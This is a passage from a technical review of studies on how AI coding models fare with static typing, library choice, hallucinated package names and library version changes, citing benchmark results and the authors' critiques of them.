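Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same software to every program and found that constrained generation usually performed worse than unconstrained generation. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of the HumanEval problems with the constraint and 82.3% without it, while Gemma 2 2B solved 32.0% and 35.7%.

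Unlike TypeScript, the type-checking software does not let a function call one defined later in the file. In one HumanEval problem, the model began to call `isPalindrome`, which it had not yet defined. The software blocked the name after its first two letters, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The resulting program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of time. The software rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs from Gemma 2 2B that the TypeScript compiler accepted.

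Biagiola and colleagues then tested constrained generation on TOML, a simple configuration file format whose syntax a checker can cover completely. It improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Constrained generation therefore works when the checker accepts everything the language allows, but such a checker is very hard to build for a language with a rich type system.

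Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues use the ordinary Rust compiler instead of rebuilding the type checker. Their method closes off a half-written program, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and can revise its code. In the header example, the compiler finds the error four and a half lines before the end of the function. The method also works with commercial models, which do not give outsiders access to token probabilities. Across seven models and two kinds of task in Rust projects, it reduced compile errors and raised the share of correct programs in most cases, compared with running the compiler after the model had finished. Early compiler feedback evidently helps somewhat in Rust, even with strong models.

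### What the 94% figure measures

Mündler and colleagues report that 94% of the compile errors in their TypeScript programs were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. The figure is a good reason to constrain types as well as syntax. People also cite it as evidence that coding agents do better in typed languages. But Irina Nazarova, the head of the software firm Evil Martians, argues in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (2026) that the figure shows which errors break a typed build, not whether agents finish more tasks.

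The published counts support her. The six models wrote 3,816 HumanEval programs, of which about 1,620 failed. Only 292 of the failures, or 18%, were compile errors. For Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the six, the share was 13%. Most of the failing programs compiled but did the wrong thing, which the type checker could not detect.

The 94% also has no counterpart in an untyped language. Some of these type errors would cause crashes or wrong answers in JavaScript. Others, like the call to `parseInt` above, would do no harm in any ordinary test. The TypeScript error count doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Doing that would require running the same programs against thorough tests with the type checker switched off.

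### Error messages with more and less detail

An experiment with Shplait, a small teaching language, came close to that design because Shplait can run a program with its type checker on or off. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) took ten correct programs of 54 to 113 lines and made six versions of each, introducing one type error per version. An agent tried to repair every version under each of four kinds of feedback. Ten complete runs with Qwen2.5-Coder 14B gave 2,400 trials.

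In one of the errors, a function that lists the contents of a tree uses `cons`, which puts a single item at the front of a list, instead of `append`, which joins two lists. With the type checker off, the agent saw only failed tests, for example one that expected `[5]` and got `[[], 5]`. The shortest type message gave the two conflicting types, a number and a list of numbers. The next level added the place where the checker found the conflict, and the fullest message also listed the other expressions that had led the checker to it.

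The table shows the percentage of trials in which the agent repaired the program. Krishnamurthi and Flatt repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and then again after replacing each name in the programs with two meaningless letters.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
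| Types in conflict | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
| Types and one location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Types and all expressions involved | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

The Qwen model did better with more detailed messages, and the three kinds of type message ranked in that order in all ten runs, apart from ties. The agent usually succeeded on its first edit or not at all, so the longer messages seem to have helped it guess the cause correctly at the start. Results varied widely between errors, however. For the mix-up of `cons` and `append`, the agent succeeded in all ten runs with either of the shorter type messages, in eight with failed tests alone, and in only two with the fullest message.

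Haiku, the stronger model, had little room to improve. Its repair rate was less than three points higher with the fullest message than with failed tests alone, and when the names were replaced, it did worse with the shortest type message than with failed tests. The advantage of types over tests is also uncertain because, as Krishnamurthi and Flatt acknowledge, switching off the type checker both removed the type information and changed the form of the feedback.

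This experiment included only errors that a type checker catches, which is the most favourable case for types. The agent's final program passed the type checker in 872 trials, and in 854 of those (97.9%) it also passed every test. This is weak evidence for the saying among users of typed languages that a program which type-checks probably works, because each program had only one fault, a type error, and removing it nearly always restored a correct program. In the TypeScript experiment, where models wrote programs from scratch, most of the failing programs had passed the type checker.

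### The Evil Martians study

Nazarova's study, published in November 2026, looked at agents working on real projects. It used public benchmarks of repository issues in ten languages, 24 of the firm's own agent runs on Rust and on Ruby on Rails (a framework for building websites in Ruby), and 104 runs on one Rails application.

Evil Martians has an interest in the result because it works in Ruby, a dynamic language. The Rails Foundation's *Agents on Rails* (2026) also reports that the foundation commissioned the firm to build its benchmark of coding agents. Evil Martians has made all its runs and scripts public, so others can check them.

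On tasks of the same difficulty, agents solved about 65% in both the typed languages (TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java, C and C++) and the dynamic ones (JavaScript, Python, Ruby and PHP), and 67% in Python. Adjusting for difficulty is important because benchmarks such as SWE-bench Multilingual take their tasks from different projects in each language. The adjustment works only to the extent that difficulty means the same thing across languages. If a task is rated difficult partly because Rust makes it hard, the adjustment removes some of the effect that the comparison is supposed to measure.

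TypeScript and JavaScript are a better pair to compare because they differ in little except types. SWE-bench Multilingual, one of the study's sources, puts their 43 tasks in a single group, and Nazarova had to correct the language labels in the benchmarks before comparing. With the corrected labels, TypeScript did not beat JavaScript in any of three benchmarks. But agents ran `tsc`, the TypeScript type checker, in only one TypeScript run out of ten, and they did not use a plugin that would have supplied type information as they edited. The comparison therefore gives good evidence about the effect of having type annotations in the code, but very little about the effect of running a type checker.

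The Rails experiment tested the effect of type checking by having agents work on the same application in plain Ruby and in versions with types added through Sorbet or RBS. In the typed versions, the agents checked the types as instructed and solved 57% to 61% of the tasks, compared with 58% in plain Ruby. The type tools took up 20% to 28% of their time. Adding a type checker to Ruby or Python also raised the cost in Endoh's much smaller task.

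An experiment of this size could easily miss a useful improvement of five or even ten points in success rate. If the 104 runs were split evenly among three versions, each version had about 35, so a success rate near 58% would have a standard error of about 8 points. The difference between two versions would have a standard error of nearly 12 points, or somewhat less if the versions are compared task by task. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence of the added time than of the lack of any benefit.

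Nazarova's finding that type errors took less than 1% of agents' time helps explain why the type checkers did so little. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single check in a web browser, longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs combined. A checker that catches type errors earlier can save at most the time that agents spend on them. It might still prevent failures, because a type error that the agent never notices takes up no time but can make the task fail.

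### Experiments and experience with type checkers

The best evidence for type checkers comes from Meta, which built the Python type checker Pyrefly. Pyrefly's 2026 PyCon US talk, *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows*, reports two experiments. In Meta's internal benchmark, where most of the code has type annotations, a type checker raised the agent's success rate from about 80% to 84%. The agent also took fewer steps and usually finished sooner. In SWE-bench Verified, whose older Python projects have few annotations, the type checker made no meaningful difference. Agents often turned to fixing type errors in neighbouring code unrelated to their task.

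The Pyrefly team concludes that type checking helps only when the code is well typed. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models and type checkers. The internal one used Claude Opus and Pyre, an older type checker, while the public one used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3 and Pyrefly. The transcript does not give the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the four-point gain is more than noise. However, the team reports its own null result, which counts in its favour, and a four-point gain is small enough to be consistent with the Rails experiment.

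The Pyrefly team found that the timing of feedback mattered at least as much as its content. When the type checker ran only at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. It worked best when it ran after every edit and its results appeared in a separate message. Even a report of zero errors helped keep agents on course. Models tended not to use the type checker even when they knew about it, so the team built a simple agent that ran it automatically.

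Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, described some of the same behaviour a year earlier in *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025). He likes typed languages, but found that agents wrote types in TypeScript and then largely ignored them. An agent would get its code running, check the types only afterwards, find many errors, and use up much of its context (the text a model can take into account at once) fixing them.

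One programmer tried the Pyrefly team's remedy of checking types after every edit, but it used up even more context and agents performed worse in his tests. He mainly blames complicated types. Agents could not understand the type definitions in TanStack Router, a TypeScript library, and tried one useless change after another. He cites Go as a good example, since it has simple types and refuses to compile code that gets them wrong. These are his impressions of agents in mid-2025, without published measurements. His results may differ from the Pyrefly team's because their checks produced different numbers of irrelevant errors, or because models have improved since then.

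### Conditions that could reconcile the results

The strength of the model explains part of the disagreement. Type messages raised the Qwen model's repair rate by up to 19 points and Haiku's by three. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of one team, found a similar pattern in the share of commits (saved sets of changes) that were fixes. With Claude Opus, fixes made up 41.7% of the 48 mainly TypeScript commits and 48.4% of the 95 mainly Python commits, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After the team switched to a GLM model on its own machines, the shares rose to 63.3% for TypeScript and 86.8% for Python. The study credits the TypeScript compiler with catching some of the weaker model's mistakes before anyone committed them. Tasks were not randomly assigned to languages, however, so the Python and TypeScript work may also have differed in difficulty.

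The benefit of static typing could also depend on project size. In a program of a hundred lines, an agent can see the definition of every function it calls. But if it changes a function that forty files use, a type checker can list every call that no longer matches the function's types, while tests catch only the broken calls they run. Endoh expected static typing to help at larger scales for this kind of reason. The repository benchmarks use large projects, but each task asks for a single fix, and most such fixes probably don't affect the whole codebase. These benchmarks are therefore a weak test of whether static typing helps more in large projects.

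TypeScript might show no advantage over JavaScript because most agents in those benchmarks never ran the type checker. The Rails agents did check their types, so that can't explain their result. The Pyrefly team's results suggest that the amount and quality of the existing annotations could account for that difference.

How much a type checker helps probably depends most on the existing tests. Every broken Shplait program failed at least five tests, and the projects behind the public benchmarks have their own test suites. A good test that reaches a type error exposes it whether or not the language has a type checker, so the checker adds little. In code with few tests, the type checker may be the only tool that reports the error, but none of these experiments measured that case. An experiment could measure it by giving the same agents one large, well-annotated project, with its tests available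 in half of the runs and removed in the other half.

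## Differences between libraries and frameworks

A model that writes correct Python can still fail when a task calls for a particular Python library. Each library has its own function names, parameters, call order and units, which the model has to recall exactly. A wrong function name crashes the program, while a wrong unit often gives a wrong answer with no error message.

### One task through two libraries

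Suppose a program has to read a file of map data that stores positions as longitude and latitude, convert them to a metric coordinate system for central Europe, and save the result. GDAL, a long-established library for geographic data, can do this in one call:

```python
gdal.VectorTranslate("out.gpkg", "in.gpkg", dstSRS="EPSG:32633")
```

The model must remember the name `VectorTranslate`, put the output file before the input file, and know that `dstSRS` sets the new coordinate system.

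Shapely, another geographic library, works on shapes already in memory. It doesn't keep track of coordinate systems or open map files, so the program needs one more library to read the file and another, usually pyproj, to convert the positions:

```python
t = Transformer.from_crs("EPSG:4326", "EPSG:32633", always_xy=True)
moved = transform(t.transform, shape)
```

If the model leaves out `always_xy=True`, pyproj reads the coordinates as latitude first, although the shapes store longitude first. The program still runs, but it moves a point in western Poland to the sea off Yemen. Units cause similar errors. Shapely's `buffer(100)` widens a shape by 100 coordinate units, which are metres after the conversion and degrees before it.

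### Scores for 170 Python libraries

In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of the code that a given model writes with a library, which they call the library's "AI coding proficiency", for 170 Python libraries. When they asked GPT-4o for the same kind of conversion with Shapely and with GDAL, the Shapely program scored 48.83 out of 100 and the GDAL program 90.28.

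They sorted the libraries into 61 scenarios, such as data visualization, so that the libraries within a scenario could all do the same tasks. GPT-4o wrote five tasks for each scenario, and each prompt named the library to use. Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and DeepSeek-R1) answered every prompt five times, for a total of 25,500 programs. The score for a program is the plain average of five parts:

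| Part | What it is meant to capture | Who or what assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Whether the code does the task | o1-mini, reading the code |
| Performance | Time and memory the code would need | o1-mini |
| Reliability | Handling of errors and unusual inputs | o1-mini |
| Maintainability | Length and complexity | A formula |
| Usability | Readability | A readability model from earlier research |

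The score does not involve running tests, and it can differ greatly from an error rate. The Shapely program could not run because of a stray closing bracket, so its pass@1 would be zero, but it earned nearly half marks. The 84% difference in Zhang and colleagues' abstract comes from this one pair of programs. Over repeated runs of the same prompt, they report a gap of up to 20%. Some of that gap also reflects the task, which suits GDAL much better than Shapely.

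Shorter programs score higher on the maintainability part of the quality score. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what the task asked, but it added many input checks, which lowered its maintainability score to 65, compared with 84 for GPT-4o, and it finished last overall. The models' ranking by quality score had almost no correlation (0.09) with their ranking on existing coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the benchmarks don't adequately measure quality, but a quality score that penalizes careful code would produce the same result. The judge may also be unfamiliar with rare libraries and could accept calls to functions that don't exist.

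The researchers paired competing libraries, which gave 188 pairs for each model, and counted a gap as significant when the two averages differed by at least half a standard deviation. Of the 1,128 comparisons, 126 (11.17%) showed a significant gap, from 8.5% for Qwen3-Coder-Plus to 14.9% for GPT-4o. Each average rests on only 25 programs. If those programs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 8% of comparisons between equally good libraries. This figure is rough because the programs answer only five tasks and so are not quite independent, but it suggests that many of the 126 gaps are noise.

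Seven pairs had a significant gap on at least three of the six models. If the 126 gaps had been distributed among the pairs at random, about four pairs would have met this threshold. A few libraries are therefore probably harder for models in general, but most gaps are specific to one model or due to chance.

The better-scoring library changed with the model in 86% of pairs. Of the database systems PostgreSQL and ArangoDB, for instance, GPT-4o did better with PostgreSQL and Qwen3-Coder-Plus with ArangoDB. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the library and the model together. However, if the libraries in every pair were equal and each model's winner were random, the winner would still change in 97% of pairs. All six models agreed on 26 pairs, compared with about six expected by chance. A shared preference is plausible for those 26, but most of the other pairs have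 no clear winner.

Two engineers classified the faults in the 814 lowest-scoring programs, and a program could have more than one. More than half (53%) did the wrong thing, such as a neural network in PyTorch that lacked the convolutional layers the prompt asked for. About 41% ignored unusual inputs, and 34% had syntax errors, most of them from GPT-4o. Only 16% misused the library, for example by calling functions that were deprecated or did not exist. However, some of the programs that did the wrong thing may have done so because the model misunderstood the library.

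The more popular library, judged by GitHub stars, scored higher in 57% of pairs (95% interval 50% to 64%). Among languages, the amount of public code predicted scores much better. The link between popularity and scores may really be weaker for libraries, but noisy scores would also make it look weaker.

Showing the model a sample program that used the library raised scores by up to 5% and narrowed the gap between competing libraries by up to 45%. The researchers tested 20 pairs of libraries, half of which they had picked for their large gaps. Gaps picked for their size tend to shrink when measured again, so 45% probably overstates the benefit.

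### Six ways to build the same web application

Frameworks require more than the libraries in these short scripts, because files, settings and several libraries have to fit together. Gu and colleagues had AI tools build 17 ordinary applications, such as a ticket-booking site and a parking-fee calculator, in each of six stacks. A stack is the set of frameworks and libraries behind an application, usually one each for the browser pages, the server and the database. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and gave no advice, and only pasted error messages into the chat until the application worked or the attempts ran out.

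Generated code solved most of the 17 tasks when it used Vue with Spring Boot, React with Express, or Django, often within one to three attempts. Code that used Svelte with FastAPI or SolidJS with Actix Web, a Rust framework, often needed more than five attempts or never worked. Gu and colleagues show the results for each stack in a heatmap without success rates, so the size of the difference is unclear.

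The paper attributes the difference to popularity, but its own figures fit that explanation badly. FastAPI has 89,400 stars on GitHub, more than Django (85,000) or Spring Boot (78,400), and Svelte has about as many as Django. FastAPI has far fewer questions on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, so the amount of accumulated discussion may matter more than current popularity. The prompts also differed, since most named a framework for the browser pages while the Django prompt let the tool pick any modern one.

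In a second experiment, the tools built eight more specialized systems, each in three alternative stacks. Gu and colleagues report one or two rounds of correction for mainstream stacks (labeled A) and five to ten for niche stacks (labeled C). In their published prompts, however, option A is Rust with Axum for one task and Elixir with Phoenix for another, while option C is a Python stack built on FastAPI for two tasks. If the labels in the results follow the prompts, some niche stacks needed fewer rounds of correction than some mainstream ones.

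Newer models have little trouble with small tasks in Svelte. On SvelteBench, a public leaderboard for that framework, 31 models have a pass@1 of 100%, including the small open model Gemma 4 31B. Most scores fall on multiples of 1/90, so each model probably wrote about 90 programs. Building a whole application is much harder, and these scores do not measure how often current models can do that in Svelte.

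### Rails and its built-in features

In August 2026, the Rails Foundation tested a single framework, Ruby on Rails, in more detail. Its benchmark has 21 small tasks in Writebook, a real Rails application, and each model attempts every task three times. Each task depends on one Rails feature that its description doesn't name, and hidden tests check whether the result works. Claude Opus 5 solved 92% of its runs. By September, the foundation had tested 17 models, which solved between 65% and 92% of their runs.

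In August, models used, unprompted, the feature that Rails provides for the task in 8% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) to 35% (Claude Fable 5) of runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 41% in September. In the other runs they mostly wrote their own version, which usually passed because the tests check only behaviour. The Rails Foundation reports that 92% of runs succeeded when the model recalled the feature, compared with 87% when it wrote its own version and 64% when it came across the feature but still used something else. Models may recall features more readily on easy tasks, so these differences do not establish that recall causes success.

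In an experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, the agent used Rails' built-in features more often when it could read the Rails guides, but its success rate hardly changed. Poor knowledge of a framework may therefore have little effect on pass rates while still adding code that a team has to maintain.

The size of the task matters far more, so a single success rate for Rails would mean very little. In the second stage, agents had to add 20 complete features to another Rails application, Fizzy. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 32% of these, compared with 92% of the small tasks. According to the Rails Foundation, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 35% at its default effort and 53% at the maximum.

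The benchmark also doesn't compare Rails with other frameworks. The Rails Foundation commissioned the benchmark partly because programmers kept saying to the foundation that Rails and AI work well together. Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* attributes this to the framework's standard names and folders and its decades of public code. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require running the same tasks in Django or Laravel too.

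### Standard library or third-party code

A program can avoid many of these problems by using only the standard library, the modules that come with the language. Its functions rarely change, whereas many third-party libraries change between versions. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, CoderEval, on which models did better when a task needed only standard imports.

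Their own work instead examines whether AI-written code can replace a third-party library. They used models, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, to rewrite popular Python packages as 44 single files that import only from the standard library. All 44 pass tests that compare their output with the original package's. However, people wrote or approved the specifications and reviewed the results, and the largest modules took five to ten or more rounds with the model, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how often a model gets such code right by itself.

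A further check used tests that people had written for the original packages and that the models had not seen. The module for YAML, a strictly defined file format, passed all 67 tests. The one for retrying failed operations passed 7 of 36, and the one for locking files passed none of 13. Test suites for 33 of 40 modules expected names that the modules did not have, because the specifications had left the names open. A module could therefore fail these tests even if its code was sound, since neither a programmer nor a model can infer a library's parameter names from the logic of an operation such as retrying.

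Replacing a library can also make code slower. Nineteen of the modules ran more than twice as fast as the originals, but six were much slower because the originals run their most demanding computations in compiled code. Encryption in pure Python took 300 to 17,000 times as long.

### Invented packages

Ding and Stevens point out that code limited to the standard library cannot import a package that does not exist. Models do invent packages, and the result can be worse than a failed import. Anyone can register a new name on PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it. This practice is known as slopsquatting.

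The first large study of nonexistent packages in generated code was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen and colleagues (2025). It examined 576,000 pieces of code generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked every package name against the live registries. The table shows the percentage of named packages that did not exist.

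| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

The best of these models does no better than the best of 2024, and the weakest does slightly better than the old commercial average. The comparison is rough, since Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth when he replaced old package lists with live checks and stopped counting certain correct imports as errors. An import's name can differ from its package's name, as with `cv2`, which comes from `opencv-python` (Raj and Sahu, 2026, *Names Can Hurt*). The 2024 rates might also fall after the same corrections. None of Churilov's five models is among the strongest of late 2026, whose rates could be lower.

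Python had a higher rate than JavaScript for all five models, whereas in 2024 JavaScript's rate was higher. Differences between languages are much larger among small models. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 10% of the packages it named in JavaScript, 13% in Python, 24% in Ruby and 45% in Rust. For a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate rose to 36% in Python but only to 49% in Rust. Go programs identify packages by web address, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses from the small models it tested did not exist.

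If DeepSeek V3.2 is representative, open models as a group no longer stand out. Small open models still do, and programmers who run models on their own machines often use them.

The prompt affects how often packages are invented as much as the model does. The models Churilov tested invented about 2% to 3% of packages when answering questions from Stack Overflow and about 5% on model-written questions. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural cases from induced ones, in which the prompt asks for a package that does not exist. Raj and Sahu found rates of up to 10% on routine Python requests and 40% to 73% on prompts they had written to induce invented packages. Rates from such prompts are useful for testing defences, but they greatly overstate how often a programmer would encounter invented packages in ordinary work.

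A missing package normally does an agent little harm, because the installation fails and the agent can try something else. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no warning. This has been rare so far. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names acquired a real package within six months, and that accidentally publishing his list made no detectable difference. However, all five models invented the same 104 names, and at least 23 of the names they suggested had hosted malware in the past. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly invent names that appear only once, which would leave an attacker fewer names worth registering.

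### Choices that models make unasked

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt specified the language and library. Programmers often specify neither, and models then tend to pick the most familiar option. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist et al., 2025), cited by Gu and colleagues, found that models chose Python for 58% of tasks where speed was critical, although a language like Rust may suit such tasks better. NumPy appeared in up to 48% of completions, even where another library might have been more suitable.

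These defaults have an uncertain effect on errors. A model that writes Python more reliably than Rust may produce more working programs by choosing Python, but those programs run more slowly. An unnecessary NumPy import adds a dependency, but NumPy's functions are among the best documented in Python, so the model is unlikely to call them incorrectly. Measuring the trade-off would require scoring the model on the same tasks with its own choice of language or library and with the better-suited alternative.

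Gu and colleagues report that their tools also favoured Python and JavaScript in tasks that suit Go or Rust. But the prompts published in the paper for those tasks required the tools to use exactly the stack given. Unless the tools ignored that requirement, which Gu and colleagues do not report, the experiment could measure how well the tools worked in each stack but not which stack they would have chosen.

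## Errors caused by library changes and versions

Even a model that has learned a library well can write calls to it that fail. The library may have changed since the code in the training data was written, or the project may use an older version than the one the calls were written for. Both problems come from API churn, in which a library's functions are added, renamed, changed or removed between versions.

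### How a mismatch arises

Popular libraries change often. In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted at least 495 API changes in the 15 releases of Rust between July 2023 and February 2025. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) found that between 33% and 71% of the functions in the Python numerical libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters over the versions studied.

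The training data mix code written for different versions of a library. An old tutorial and a recent project may call the same function differently, and usually neither names the library version. The model tends to learn whichever form is more common. The training data also end at a fixed date, so they don't cover functions added later.

Projects usually pin their libraries to specific versions. For example, the line `torch==1.10.0` in a Python `requirements.txt` file makes the installer fetch exactly that version of PyTorch. Cipollone and colleagues collected about 70,000 such files from GitHub and found that many pinned versions were well behind the latest release, some by several years. The correct library call therefore depends on the pinned version, and the model may never have learned which calls work in that version.

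Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example. The task is to compute a modified Bessel function, a standard function in physics and engineering. The program should use PyTorch's own version if the pinned release has one, and may use another library if not. The right line depends on the release:

```python
torch.special.i0(x)                            # PyTorch 1.10
torch.from_numpy(scipy.special.i0(x.numpy()))  # PyTorch 1.9
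```

A coding assistant attempted the task for PyTorch 1.10. It searched the web several times, found nothing confirming that the built-in function was available in that release, and implemented the function itself. The built-in function would have passed the test, which allowed an error of about 0.001%. For large inputs, the assistant used the approximation eˣ/√(2πx), which is off by about 0.6% at x = 20. Misra and colleagues suggest that adding one more term would have been enough, but that would still leave an error of about 0.02%.

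### Calls that are gone, deprecated or too new

Code crashes when it calls a function that the library has removed, such as `scipy.histogram`, or one that is too new for the pinned version, such as `torch.special.i0` on PyTorch 1.9. A deprecated function still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `torch.svd`, which PyTorch has replaced with `torch.linalg.svd`.

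Whether a program passes depends on what the benchmark checks:

| Call | Installed version | Result | Tests of behaviour | Tests that also reject deprecated calls | Match with one expected function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `scipy.histogram` | SciPy after its removal | crash | fail | fail | fail |
| `torch.special.i0` | PyTorch 1.9 | crash | fail | fail | fail |
| `torch.svd` | PyTorch after its deprecation | correct | pass | fail | fail |
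| `scipy.special.i0` | PyTorch 1.10 | correct | pass | pass | fail |

Tests in GitChameleon 2.0 sometimes reject code that uses deprecated features. In one problem, GPT-4o mini wrote a program that drew a chart with Seaborn 0.13.0 and set its smoothing with the deprecated parameter `bw`. The program failed because the test forbade `bw`, not because Seaborn raised an error.

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores programs by a lenient rule, which accepts deprecated functions that still work, and a strict rule, which rejects them. Its benchmark, VersiBCB, takes Python problems from an existing benchmark, BigCodeBench, and fixes the versions of all the libraries each program needs. On 82 tasks where a deprecated function would still work, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, passed 25 (30.5%) under the lenient rule. Seven of those programs relied on deprecated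 functions, so 18 (22.0%) passed under the strict rule. When the model had to adapt existing code to a different version, 53 programs passed under the lenient rule and 35 under the strict one.

Earlier models often generated deprecated calls. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found them in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries, and Lin and colleagues cite a rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5. These figures come from code completion with old models and do not measure how many programs failed.

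Replacing only the old function name with the new one can produce a program that runs but gives wrong results. For example, `torch.linalg.svd` returns the transpose of one of the matrices that `torch.svd` returns. Lin and colleagues instead edited the weights of three small models to change what the models had learned about particular functions. The edited models produced the new calls more often, but the best existing editing method also changed their answers to unrelated prompts. Limiting the edits to layers that mattered mainly for the function in question reduced this side effect.

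### Writing for an older version

GitChameleon 2.0 tests whether a model can write code for a stated library version. Its 328 Python problems cover 26 libraries, and each is built around a documented change. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, mostly within the models' training period, so the model usually has to choose the right version from those it has already seen. Hidden tests run the program with the stated version installed.

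Five leading models of the time scored between 48.5% (GPT-4.1) and 51.2% (o1). Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the five are effectively tied. Smaller models usually did worse, but not at every setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at the lowest randomness setting but five points ahead when averaged over ten runs at a higher one.

Not all of the failures are version errors. Every problem in the benchmark involves a library change, so it can't be used to measure how often the models would fail on comparable problems about unchanged functions. The models did very well on NumPy and notably worse on web frameworks, which suggests that their familiarity with a library also matters.

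Version problems seem to require skills that contest problems do not. Across models, GitChameleon 2.0 scores had a correlation of 0.13 with scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems, and 0.68 with scores on SWE-bench.

### Newer models and the effect of stating the version

LibEvoBench, published in June 2026, has results for more recent models. It asks them to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters. Cipollone and colleagues compared functions that stayed the same across all tracked versions with functions that were added, removed or changed. These are the average scores, in percent, for the best models of each family, including two from OpenAI:

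| Model | Unchanged functions | Changing functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Models scored about the same on unchanged functions whichever version the question concerned. On changing functions, scores fell towards the newest versions, and Cipollone and colleagues report that the models' training cut-offs do not explain the decline. A plausible cause is that newer functions have had less time to appear in public code, so there is less training code that uses them. Letting three models reason before answering raised their scores on PyTorch, but the gap between changing and unchanged functions still widened from release to release.

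LibEvoBench compares names and parameters with an expected answer and does not run the code, so a different function that does the same job counts as wrong. Its scores therefore do not convert into failure rates for programs.

When models had to fill in a missing call, a description of the function raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but adding a comment with the library and version number brought no measurable further improvement. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious".

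The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because more than four fifths of the functions in this task never changed, so the version number could not affect the right answer for them. The comparison appears to include all the functions, so a real benefit for the ones that changed could be too diluted to see. Better evidence comes from the task of recalling parameters for a stated version, where generally 6% to 14% of the parameters that models gave belonged to a different version of the same function.

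### Rust

Rust publishes a new release about every six weeks. RustEvo² covers 588 API changes from releases 1.71 to 1.84, 380 in the standard library and 208 in 15 popular third-party libraries. A model wrote a programming task and tests for each change, without naming the function in the task. Ten models from early 2025 or earlier solved 56.1% of the tasks when the change came before their training cut-off and 32.5% when it came after.

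Some of the programs counted as failures may work, because Liang and colleagues designed the tests to tell old usage from new. In their opening example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to get a reference to the first few elements of a list. Rust 1.77 had added a safe function for this a month before the model's cut-off, but the model used the older method, which bypasses some of the compiler's safety checks. Its program worked but was weaker in style and safety.

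In RustEvo², models did best on newly available functions (65.8%) and much worse when a function kept its name and parameters but behaved differently (38.0%). In GitChameleon 2.0, changes in behaviour were the easiest kind and new features the hardest. The results for new features may differ because the model must use the new function in RustEvo², but in GitChameleon 2.0 it often has to manage without a function that the pinned version lacks. The disagreement on changes in behaviour is harder to explain, though GitChameleon 2.0 has few such problems.

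Rust's compiler rejects calls to functions that the installed version of a library lacks, so an agent would learn of those errors before running the code. The compiler would not warn it that a function's behaviour had changed.

### Why documentation helps only partly

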